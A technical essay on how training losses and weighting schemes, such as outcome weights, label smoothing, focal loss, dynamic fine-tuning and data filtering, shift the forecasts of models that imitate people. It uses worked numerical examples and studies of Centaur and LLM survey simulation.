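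Some routine training techniques also change the best forecast. *Label smoothing* trains the model as if a small share of each observation had been spread evenly over all possible outcomes, which discourages overconfidence. With 10% smoothing, the best forecast for the person who says yes 70% of the time becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. Shao and colleagues extended the technique to other proper scores and found that it tended to have little effect on the models. In an example with 100 outcomes, one of them certain, a model that forecasts the smoothed probabilities has an expected spherical reward of 0.9011, and a model that gives the certain outcome a probability of 1 has 0.9010. The smoothed forecast is still the unique best one, but the reward increases so little towards it that training barely moves the model in that direction.

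### Do small errors add up?

During training, the imitator is always given the person's earlier actions, but when it acts, it is given its own. Suppose that at each step of a task, the imitator has a 1% chance of doing something she wouldn't, as long as it has made no mistakes so far. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make one mistake on average in a 100-step task. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to a situation that her record doesn't cover, and the imitator gets every remaining step wrong. It would then get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

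With an error rate of ε and a task of *H* steps, the expected number of wrong steps in this worst case is about ε*H*²/2 when ε*H* is small, so doubling the task's length quadruples the expected number of wrong steps. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur even in an environment with only three states. Researchers responded with methods such as DAgger, in which the expert says what she would have done in the situations the imitator reaches. The imitator then learns to recover, but the expert has to stay available throughout training.

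Foster and colleagues show that the older analysis was too pessimistic about training on the log score because it assumed that training counts wrong actions one step at a time. By the chain rule, the log scores of the individual actions add up to the log score of the whole sequence, so training scores the sequence as a single outcome. If each complete task is one demonstration, the earlier bound on the Hellinger distance applies to entire tasks and has no term for their length. This independence from length requires the network to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, a longer task has more parameters to learn.

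They then use this distance to limit how much reward the imitator can lose. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4*R* times the distance, where *R* is the most reward available in the whole task. For a task that either succeeds or fails, *R* is 1, so the bound doesn't depend on the task's length. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, *R* equals the number of steps, so the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than its square. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this growth, even one that consults the expert during training.

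People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and the guarantees are weaker for experts who vary in this way. When every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total shortfall below a fixed amount can still grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. The number grows only in proportion to the length if no single action makes much difference to the final outcome. When no candidate predictor is exactly right, the error that remains after training can again grow with the task's length.

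Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to keep the expert's total the same, making the task longer didn't noticeably increase the imitator's shortfall. In a text task, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the correct order, the imitator did worse on longer strings. They attribute this to the task, because closing longer strings takes a more complex network.

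### Centaur

The largest test of this kind of training on human behaviour is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on this text with the log score, counting the loss only on participants' responses. They adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and went through the data once.

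They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. They also tested Centaur on experiments that it had not seen. One of these gave a familiar game a new cover story, one added a third option to a game with two, and one used logical reasoning problems, a type of task missing from the training data. The average log losses were:

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised cognitive models |
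|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

The losses in the first row correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% on what the participant did. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that Binz and colleagues compared. The logical reasoning result also improved, but only from about 15% to 19%.

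The specialised models were at somewhat of a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to a participant's earlier choices and then predict that participant's later ones. Fine-tuning may also be unnecessary. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes small cognitive models as computer code, matched or exceeded Centaur without fine-tuning.

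All of these losses measure how well Centaur predicts a participant's next choice given that participant's real earlier choices, but an imitator has to continue from its own choices. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in the horizon task, a game where players repeatedly choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Its average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another game, some people learn by simple habit, some plan ahead, and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same range of strategies. This is what we would want from an imitator that sees its own earlier answers, as in the office example.

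### Good predictions, poor simulations

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and reached a less favourable conclusion. In their first game, two slot machines paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swapped without warning after 50 rounds. People usually notice within several rounds and switch. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model in this game better than plain Llama did. When Centaur and Llama played the game themselves, however, Centaur adapted more weakly after the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end.

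For example, suppose a player makes 100 choices and switches machines only once, shortly after the swap. A crude predictor that always gives a 99% chance of repeating the last choice has an average log loss of about 0.06, which corresponds to a geometric average of more than 94% on the player's actual moves. But if it plays the game itself, it switches at random, regardless of the payouts, and has a 61% chance of never switching in the last 50 rounds. The player's switch is the most interesting part of their behaviour, but it is only one of the 100 terms averaged in the loss.

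A perfect predictor would not have this problem, because draws from the exact probabilities reproduce whole games correctly. The crude predictor's loss is low but not close to the lowest possible, and its remaining error is in the predictions that matter for simulating play. Once the simulation has repeated the same choice through 30 rounds of bad payouts, its history also no longer resembles those in the human data.

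The second game was the horizon task again, with data from 31 people. Players first make four forced choices, then either one or six free ones, and people explore more when they have six. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's play didn't show this difference, and that its choices didn't improve over the six rounds as people's did. Binz and colleagues had compared average rewards and a measure of exploration, which a simulation can match without getting the order of choices right. In the third test, players had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur had not trained on this test, and a specialised model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did.

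The first game is weaker evidence about people than the other two because Namazova and colleagues generated its reference data with the learning model instead of recording participants. But they sampled Centaur's choices at a temperature of 1, directly from its predicted probabilities, so sharpening or trimming the distribution can't explain the mismatch.

### Does Centaur use the instructions?

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu find that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when given no task at all, but did worse than them in some other tasks without the history of choices.

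In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks it had predicted best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when only the choices were left, and on all four when the instructions were missing or misleading. It did best with the original text on every task, so it was using the context to some extent.

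Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The log score, however, rewards the use of any cue that improves prediction. If people's earlier choices help to predict their later ones, a good predictor should use them, so Centaur isn't necessarily making a mistake when it beats a specialised model without instructions. Its response to the order to output J is more worrying. A person who read that order would press J every time, but Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the real instructions. No participant in the training data had received such an order, so the loss had never penalised this behaviour.

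Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study. He says that four tasks don't refute the wider research programme, but that Liu and Ding have done enough to "shift the burden of proof". This seems right for someone building an imitator, because people usually run one to use it with new instructions, and good predictions under familiar instructions don't show that it will follow new ones.

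### The spread of survey answers

Surveys allow a more direct check, because many people answer the same question and researchers can compare the share who chose each option with the model's forecast. They can also train the model on those shares instead of on individual answers. This doesn't change the best forecast under log loss, because if 70 of 100 people said yes, the total loss over their answers is 100 times the loss against a 70/30 split. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) mentions two earlier studies that fitted a model's token probabilities to survey shares in this way, and proposes a method that also learns how answers shift between groups of respondents. It reports that the results can be closer to the true distribution than the training data were.

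Without such training, models match people's answers poorly. *AlignSurvey* (2025) tested several general-purpose models on three surveys. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, GPT-4o matched 33% of individual answers, and 34% when the prompt included examples. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about preferences in air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model gave consistent results when sampled repeatedly, but the models disagreed widely with one another, even on the most likely choice, so they can't all be right about the same population.

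Fine-tuning can bring the variance of a model's answers close to that of real answers while the distributions still differ. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions. The average variance was 0.10 for the real answers, 0.06 for an off-the-shelf model, and 0.09 for each of two models fine-tuned on survey data. Even so, a statistical test detected a difference between the simulated and real distributions on 20 questions for the off-the-shelf model, 21 for one fine-tuned model, and all 22 for the other. In one of the worst cases, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

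Training on survey data can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured how well models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and how much of the spread in human answers they kept. Training on people's survey answers, or on pairs of better and worse answers, raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 percentage points but lowered the spread by 0.05 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the human level. The most accurate model matched 57.9% of answers and kept half the human spread, while one that matched 38.4% kept 73%. This is the same trade-off as in the yes/no example, where moving towards the most common answer improves accuracy but makes the overall pattern less human.

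Most of the loss of spread came earlier, during fine-tuning on instructions and responses. When the same study followed Tulu 3, an open language model, through its training stages, this fine-tuning lowered the spread by 0.63, about half of the original model's spread, and barely changed accuracy. Even with the log score, training a model to imitate good responses to instructions does not specifically reward it for varying as the public does. The next stage, which trained the model on people's preferences between responses, raised the spread by 0.05.

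On this evidence, preference tuning is not the main cause of narrow answers, but it can still move a model away from human behaviour. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) isolated its effect by using only responses that people had written. If a model starts at the exact human distribution, giving more weight to either the responses people prefer or the ones they dislike moves the best forecast away from that distribution. In the experiments, preference weighting made models better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. But in all four settings, models trained with it predicted new human responses worse, by log loss, than models trained with equal weighting.

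## What happens when some observed outcomes are weighted more heavily?

A designer who cares more about some answers than others might multiply the whole loss by a larger number whenever the person gives one of them. This factor is an *outcome weight*. In the yes/no example, suppose the designer triples the loss whenever the person says no, to make the predictor more careful about refusals. Training then pushes the predictor to expect too many refusals, and its best forecast of "yes" falls from 70% to 43.75%.

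### The reweighted distribution

To see where that number comes from, let *w*ᵢ be the weight on outcome *i*, and S(*q*, *i*) the unweighted loss from stating *q* when *i* happens. The expected weighted loss is

Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ S(*q*, *i*).

Let W = Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ be the average weight, and let *r*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/W. The *r*ᵢ add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the expected loss equals

W × Σ *r*ᵢ S(*q*, *i*).

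The sum is the expected loss, without any weights, of forecasting somebody who behaves according to *r*. W doesn't depend on the forecast, so if S is strictly proper, as the log and Brier scores are, the unique best forecast is *r*. This differs from *p* unless everything she does has the same weight.

In the example, weighting turns the 70% chance of yes into 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the 30% chance of no into 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. These add up to 1.6, so the forecast that minimizes expected weighted loss gives yes a probability of 0.7/1.6 = 43.75%. With the log score, that forecast has an expected weighted loss of 1.10, compared with 1.33 for the true 70%. An imitator that draws its answers from the 43.75% forecast refuses most requests, although she grants most of them.

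The calculation is quicker in odds, because the weights just multiply them. Odds of 7 to 3 on yes become 7 to 9.

Weighting changes the frequency of rare behaviour even more in relative terms. Suppose she sends a reply to the wrong customer 1% of the time, and the designer multiplies the loss by ten when she does because the mistake is serious. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so the imitator makes the mistake 9.2% of the time. With a weight of 100, it makes the mistake just over half the time. The weight applies to her mistakes, not the imitator's, so the predictor reduces its loss by giving them a higher probability, although the designer presumably wanted fewer of them.

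### Undoing the weights

If the weights are known, the designer can reverse the distortion by dividing each stated probability by its weight and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. In the yes/no example, 0.4375 stays as it is and 0.5625 becomes 0.1875. The total is 0.625, and 0.4375/0.625 = 0.7.

This correction is exact if every weight is positive and the predictor has found the best forecast, *r*. Division can't recover the probability of an outcome whose weight is zero. If the predictor is wrong about *r*, the error carries over to the corrected forecast. For example, if the predictor gives the mistake 8% instead of 9.2%, the corrected probability is 0.86% instead of 1%.

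Rescaling is impractical for written answers because it requires summing the adjusted probabilities of every possible text. The imitator can instead draft a whole answer, keep it with a probability inversely proportional to its weight, and start again if it discards the draft. With the tripled loss, it would keep every yes and about a third of the noes. Out of 10,000 drafts, it would keep about 4,375 yeses and 1,875 noes, so 70% of the answers it sends would be yeses.

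### A weighted score in economics

Economists ran into this problem when they compared forecasts of numbers such as inflation. Someone who mainly worries about a recession wants to know which forecaster is most accurate when growth is low. In 2007 Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the observed value. According to Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, two groups pointed out in 2011 that this score is improper and favours forecasts that put too much probability in the region of interest. One of the groups, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), warned in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that forecasters could game a test based on the score.

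The problem is clearest when the weight is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Suppose the region is recessions, and the true probability of a recession is 5%. A forecaster can multiply the probability of every recession outcome by 20, which lowers the log loss by ln 20, or about 3.0, every time a recession happens. This leaves zero probability for normal growth, which occurs 95% of the time, but the forecaster isn't penalized because those outcomes have weight 0.

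Holzmann and Klar prove that the rule stays proper if we apply the weights to the forecast before scoring it, as well as to the loss. The next section covers such rules.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often give outcomes a weight of zero without thinking of it as weighting. After a disaster, they ask who predicted it and ignore the forecasts made at other times. If forecasters are judged only after disasters, their best strategy is always to predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after they had failed to warn the public. The scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

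Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and random noise. A perfect forecaster sees the predictable part and states the correct distribution around it. A second forecaster knows only the overall bell curve. An "extremist" sees the predictable part too, but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows their average losses on all outcomes and on those above 1.64, the highest 5%.

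| Forecaster | CRPS, all | Log score, all | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Overall curve only | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

On all outcomes, the extremist is by far the worst. On the highest 5%, the extremist beats the perfect forecaster under both scores.

This happens because unpredictable noise normally contributes a lot to an unusually high outcome. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, and the extremist's is centred on 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect disappears when the predictable part accounts for most of the variation, because a perfect forecaster then predicts most high outcomes.

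The same bias appears in business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its sales forecast was any good. Even a well-calibrated forecast looks too low if the shop checks it only on days when it sells out early.

When a model imitates a person, the noise in the outcomes is the person's own variability. Suppose a team evaluates two predictors only on the requests that the person refused. One predicts the true 30% chance of a refusal and has a log loss of 1.20. The other always predicts a 90% chance and has a log loss of 0.11. The team would choose the second and get an imitator that refuses nearly every request.

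Lerch and colleagues note that sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. The team could collect every request where a predictor put the chance of refusal at around 90% and check whether she refused about 90% of them. This would expose the bad predictor, because she would have refused only 30% of those requests.

### Context weights

A *context weight* depends only on information available to the predictor before the scored outcome. For instance, the designer might give requests from long-standing customers double weight. Within any one situation, every possible answer has the same weight, so the reweighted distribution *r* equals *p*. If the weight is zero, the loss does not directly constrain the forecast in that situation.

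As Allen (2023) notes in *Weighted scoringRules*, a weight that keeps a rule proper can still change which of two imperfect forecasts scores better.

For weighting to leave the best forecasts unchanged, the predictor's input must include whatever determines the weight. The person in the earlier example says yes to 90% of requests on Mondays and 50% on Fridays. If the designer triples the loss on Fridays and the input includes the day, the best forecasts are still 90% and 50%. If the input doesn't include the day, the best single forecast moves from 70% to (0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 60%. Refusals are more common on Fridays, so the extra Friday weight gives refusals a higher weight on average than yeses, as an outcome weight would.

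In written answers, the weight on a token can safely depend on anything written before it. Giving the explanation a tenth of the weight of the opening yes or no is harmless, because a token's place in the answer is known before the model predicts it. Tripling the loss on explanations that follow a "no" is also harmless, provided that the "no" itself keeps its normal weight. The usual practice of masking the prompt, as in the Centaur experiments, gives zero weight to text that the imitator never has to write.

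An outcome weight is a weight that depends on which token comes next. Suppose the person being imitated writes a number 20% of the time at a certain point in her replies, and the designer doubles the loss on numbers because they carry important information. The forecast that minimizes the model's expected loss then rises from 20% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%.

Outcome weights can also arise by accident. A training program might average the token losses within each answer, and then average across answers. This divides each answer's loss by its length, which nobody knows until the person being imitated finishes writing. If half of that person's answers have 10 tokens and half have 40, the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives the short ones a probability of 80% instead of 50%. Adding up the token losses without dividing by the answer's length avoids this.

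### Class weights

Classifiers often have to recognise something rare, such as a disease that few patients have. A common technique is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, so that common classes don't dominate the loss. Copying the rare examples until the classes are equally large has the same effect on the expected loss.

For the person with no visible pattern in her answers, inverse-frequency weights change the predictor's forecast from 70/30 to 50/50. They also raise the forecast probability of the 1% mistake to 50%. If the predictor can see the day, its forecast of a yes falls from 90% to 79% on Mondays and from 50% to 30% on Fridays.

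These numbers make sense as measures of evidence. A forecast below 50% on Fridays means that a request is less likely than usual to get a yes that day. A doctor who wants to flag suspicious cases may find this useful, but an imitator that acts on it refuses far too often. If the designer needs class weights for another reason, dividing the forecasts by those weights afterwards recovers the person's rates.

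### Filtering demonstrations

Developers also filter their data, keeping only demonstrations that turned out well. This gives good results a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight of 0, so the best-scoring forecast is the person's behaviour given that the result was good. Unlike most outcome weights, this one often has the effect the designer wants. If developers remove every reply that went to the wrong customer, training gives the imitator no incentive to make that mistake.

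In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics, attempt 100,000 questions four times each. They kept the roughly 140,000 answers that a checking program marked as correct, then used the log score to train the model to imitate them. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 24.0%.

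As a side effect, filtering applies a context weight to each situation. This weight is the factor W in the derivation, which is now the share of attempts that succeeded. A question that the model answers correctly in three of four attempts contributes three examples, and one that it never answers correctly contributes none.

The filter's designer needs to define success carefully when luck is involved. Suppose a salesperson takes a risky approach with 20% of clients and a careful one with the rest. The risky approach produces an exceptional sale half the time, and the careful one does so 5% of the time. If the designer keeps only exceptional sales, the risky approach contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the careful one 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Because the filter has removed all the risks that didn't pay off, the imitator takes the risky approach with 71% of clients rather than 20%.

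### Focal loss

Some losses use weights that depend on the model's forecast. *Focal loss*, introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, multiplies the log score by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. With γ = 2, an outcome the model gave a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the model predicts poorly.

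Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. The forecast that minimizes expected focal loss still ranks the outcomes correctly, so a classifier that picks the likeliest outcome loses no accuracy. But with two outcomes, that forecast is too close to 50% except when the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. With γ = 2, it is about 58% for the person who says yes 70% of the time, and about 15% for the 1% mistake. Focal loss distorts the forecast for this rare mistake more than multiplying the mistake's loss by ten does.

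Charoenphakdee and colleagues also give a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the best forecast. It divides each stated probability *v* by

(1 − *v*)^γ − γ(1 − *v*)^(γ−1) *v* ln *v*

and rescales the results to add up to 1. This resembles the correction for fixed outcome weights, except that the divisor depends on the forecast.

On real networks with standard training, the formula made stated confidence match accuracy much better on photographs of house numbers, but worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that large networks with limited data become overconfident, which partly cancels the underconfidence that focal loss encourages. In that case the network hasn't reached the best forecast, and the formula overcorrects. In support, they found that the formula worked less well with bigger networks and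 smaller datasets.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues proposed a weight that works in the opposite direction. They were concerned that the log score produces very large updates when the model gives a low probability to a token in the training text, and that these updates make the model memorise its examples. Their method, *dynamic fine-tuning*, multiplies each token's log score by the probability the model gave to that token, so improbable tokens count for less.

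The program treats this multiplier as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If *q* is the probability of the observed token, the gradient of −ln *q* is −1/*q* times the gradient of *q*. Multiplying by *q* cancels the fraction and leaves minus the gradient of *q*. Wu and colleagues derive this in an appendix and conclude that their method directly maximises the probability of the target token. That objective is the linear rule, which isn't proper, so their suggestion in the same appendix that the method improves calibration is hard to accept as a general claim.

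In the yes/no example, the average push on the model's raw number was 0.7 − *p* under the log score. It is now

0.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) − 0.3 × *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.4 × *p*(1 − *p*),

which is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1. The forecast keeps climbing towards 100% yes, although a real training run may stop long before it gets there.

The derivation for outcome weights also shows this. Suppose the model starts at 50%, so yes and no have equal weights and the best forecast is 70%. Once the model forecasts 70%, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and the best forecast becomes 84%. Repeating the update gives 93%, then 97%. Each round multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3.

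Sharpening of this kind seems to help a great deal on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 18.0% after training with the log score and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 23.6% and 37.2%. Wu and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 1, so any probability the models left on bad steps affected the results. A lower temperature might have provided some of the same gain.

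The method did worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users. The log score raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. This may be because the model learns very little from correct answers to which it gives a low probability. At a probability of 1%, the formula gives a push of 0.004 in the yes/no example, compared with 0.69 under the log score.

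In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the linear rule itself, which they describe as essentially equivalent, with the log score. They found that the better choice depended on how well the model could already predict the training text. On mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning, it scored 36.5% after training with the linear rule and 22.7% after training with the log score. On medical questions, where models started at about 0.5, the two rules performed similarly. On text puzzles that were new to the models, where the starting probability was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% after training with the log score and none after training with the linear rule.

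A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, and any valid method of reaching it is acceptable. If a model gets a problem right 70% of the time and scatters its other answers, moving all its probability to the most common answer makes it right every time. The log score, however, also rewards the model for reproducing incidental choices in the worked solutions. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens to which their trained model gave the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

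An imitator is supposed to reproduce her refusals of 30% of requests, as well as her habits of phrasing. Correcting the forecasts afterwards doesn't help, because the best forecast is 100% whether the person the model was trained on says yes 70% or 90% of the time.

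## How can some dimensions count for more without changing the best answer?

Outcome weights can change the best answer because they depend on what the person does. A designer can avoid this by splitting the score into parts that are each proper and multiplying each part by a *component weight*, a number that stays the same whatever the person does. One part might grade the forecast of whether she refuses, and another the forecast of her wording.

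### Adding proper rules together

Take several proper rules, and let Lₖ(*q*, *p*) be the expected loss under rule *k*. Because each rule is proper,

Lₖ(*p*, *p*) ≤ Lₖ(*q*, *p*)

for the true distribution *p* and every forecast *q*. Multiplying both sides by a weight *a*ₖ that isn't negative, and adding up over the rules, gives

Σ *a*ₖLₖ(*p*, *p*) ≤ Σ *a*ₖLₖ(*q*, *p*).

The weighted sum is therefore proper too. If one of the rules is strictly proper and has a positive weight, its inequality is strict for every *q* other than *p*, so the sum is strictly proper. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) states both facts and suggests using them to combine scores for extreme events such as heavy rain.

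A rule in the sum can grade only part of the forecast. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) apply the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome, for instance reducing a long reply to "refusal" or "not a refusal", and score the result with a proper rule. They then add several of these scores together. A score for one feature is usually not strictly proper, since many forecasts get that feature right, but several such scores together can determine the whole distribution. In the CRPS, for example, the Brier score at each threshold determines one point of the curve F, and the scores at all thresholds together determine the entire curve.

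### Weighting one category

The full Brier score is already a sum, with one part for each possible outcome. With a weight *w*ᵢ on each part, it becomes

Σ *w*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *o*ᵢ is 1 if outcome *i* happened and 0 otherwise. Its excess loss is Σ *w*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)², by the same calculation as for the unweighted score, so the true distribution is still a best forecast.

Suppose two designers both want refusals to count three times as much for the person who says yes 70% of the time. One triples the "no" part of the Brier score. The other triples the whole Brier score whenever she says no. The expected losses are:

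| Stated probability of yes | "No" part tripled | Whole loss tripled after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| 0.4375 | 1.12 | 0.79 |

The "no" part penalises the predictor both for unexpected refusals and for expecting refusals that don't happen. Tripling this part triples both penalties, so the best prediction stays the same. Tripling the whole loss only after a "no" would let the predictor lower its expected loss by overestimating the chance of refusal.

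With two outcomes, the gaps for "yes" and "no" are always the same size, so weighting one of them only multiplies the total by a constant. With more outcomes, weights can change how much one predictor's errors count relative to another's. Suppose she grants a full extension 50% of the time, grants a shorter one 20% of the time, refuses but offers an alternative 20% of the time, and flatly refuses 10% of the time. One predictor overstates the probability of a refusal with an alternative by 5 percentage points and understates that of a flat refusal by 5. Another makes errors of the same size on the two kinds of extension. Both have an excess loss of 0.005 under the ordinary Brier score. If flat refusals have a weight of 10, the first predictor's excess loss rises to 0.0275 and the second's stays at 0.005.

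*Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2012) derives weights from a baseline distribution, such as market prices or, for an imitator, the rates at which people in general give each answer. One of its families of scores includes a Brier score that weights each category by 1 divided by its baseline probability, so a category with a baseline of 10% has five times the weight of one with a baseline of 50%. Forbes shows that this family is compatible with the log score, meaning that both pull a forecast at the baseline in the same direction. This gives a designer some of the log score's emphasis on rare behaviour without infinite losses.

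### A decision and its wording

The same approach works for written answers. Let *q*(*d*) be the stated probability of the person's decision and *q*(*t* | *d*) the stated probability of her text given that decision. The weighted loss is

−*a* ln *q*(*d*) − *b* ln *q*(*t* | *d*).

Neither part is strictly proper for the whole answer, so the sum rule shows only that the total is proper. The earlier chain rule split of the excess log loss shows that the total is strictly proper if *a* and *b* are both positive. The weighted excess loss is *a* times the divergence for the decision plus *b* times the average divergence for the text. It is zero only when the predictor gives each decision the right probability and has the right distribution of texts after every decision she ever makes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the true probability of every complete answer.

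In the earlier example, a predictor's errors about her explanations after a "no" added 0.3 to its excess loss. Suppose the predictor also states a 90% chance of yes, which adds 0.15. Without weights, the error about the decision makes up about a third of the total. If the explanation text gets a tenth of the decision's weight, the error about the decision makes up 84%.

This split assumes the decision comes first. If she gives her reasons and then decides, the natural split is the text followed by the decision given the text. Her reasons usually reveal the decision, so the loss on it is small and a larger weight has little effect. A designer who cares about the overall rate of refusals could add a log score for the total probability of a refusal. The sum would still be strictly proper, but computing it exactly would require adding up that probability over every text she might write.

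### Separate scores and contradictions

In this example, the text is scored *given* the decision. Scoring each dimension separately would lose the connection between them.

Suppose the person decides two things about every request, whether to extend the deadline and whether to delay the invoice. She says yes to both half the time and no to both the other half. One predictor forecasts this pattern correctly, while another treats the answers as two independent coin flips. Both give each answer a 50% chance of being yes, so both have a log loss of 0.693 nats per question, or 1.386 in total. An imitator that samples from the second forecast gives one yes and one no on half of all requests, which she never does. Changing the weights on the two questions doesn't separate the predictors, because they tie on each one.

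The joint log score, which grades the probability given to the pair, separates them. The first predictor gives each of the two pairs that occur a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. The second gives every pair a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.386. Scoring the first answer, and then the second given the first, also separates them. The first predictor then has a loss of 0.693 on the first answer and 0 on the second, and the designer can weight the two losses however she likes.

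A trainer can also keep the separate scores and add a small multiple of the joint score. With a multiple of 0.1, the totals are 1.455 for the predictor that knows the pattern and 1.525 for the other. The sum rule guarantees that the true joint distribution is the unique best forecast.

Another option is to score each answer given all the others. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) includes this method, Besag's pseudo-likelihood, among the uses of proper rules and applies it to image analysis, where it makes the calculations much simpler. Here it detects the contradictions, because the coin-flip predictor has a loss of 1.386 and the true forecast has a loss of 0. But a forecast of 90% yes to both and 10% no to both also has a loss of 0, since either answer still determines the other, so the score doesn't determine the overall rate of yes. This problem goes away if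 every combination of answers has nonzero probability, because the conditional probabilities then determine the joint distribution.

For lists of numbers, the *variogram score* weights pairs of dimensions. For each pair, it takes the gap between the two dimensions, usually raised to a power, and compares the forecast's average with the observed value. Pic and colleagues show that the score is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is proper. It can't detect a forecast that is too high by the same amount in every dimension, so it works best alongside scores for the individual dimensions.

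### Weighting thresholds

A designer can also give some of the thresholds *x* in the CRPS more weight than others. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is the area under

*w*(*x*) × (F(*x*) − *o*(*x*))²,

where *o*(*x*) is 1 if the observed number is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Its excess loss is the area under *w*(*x*) times the squared difference between the stated and true versions of F. The score is proper for any weight function that is never negative, and strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere.

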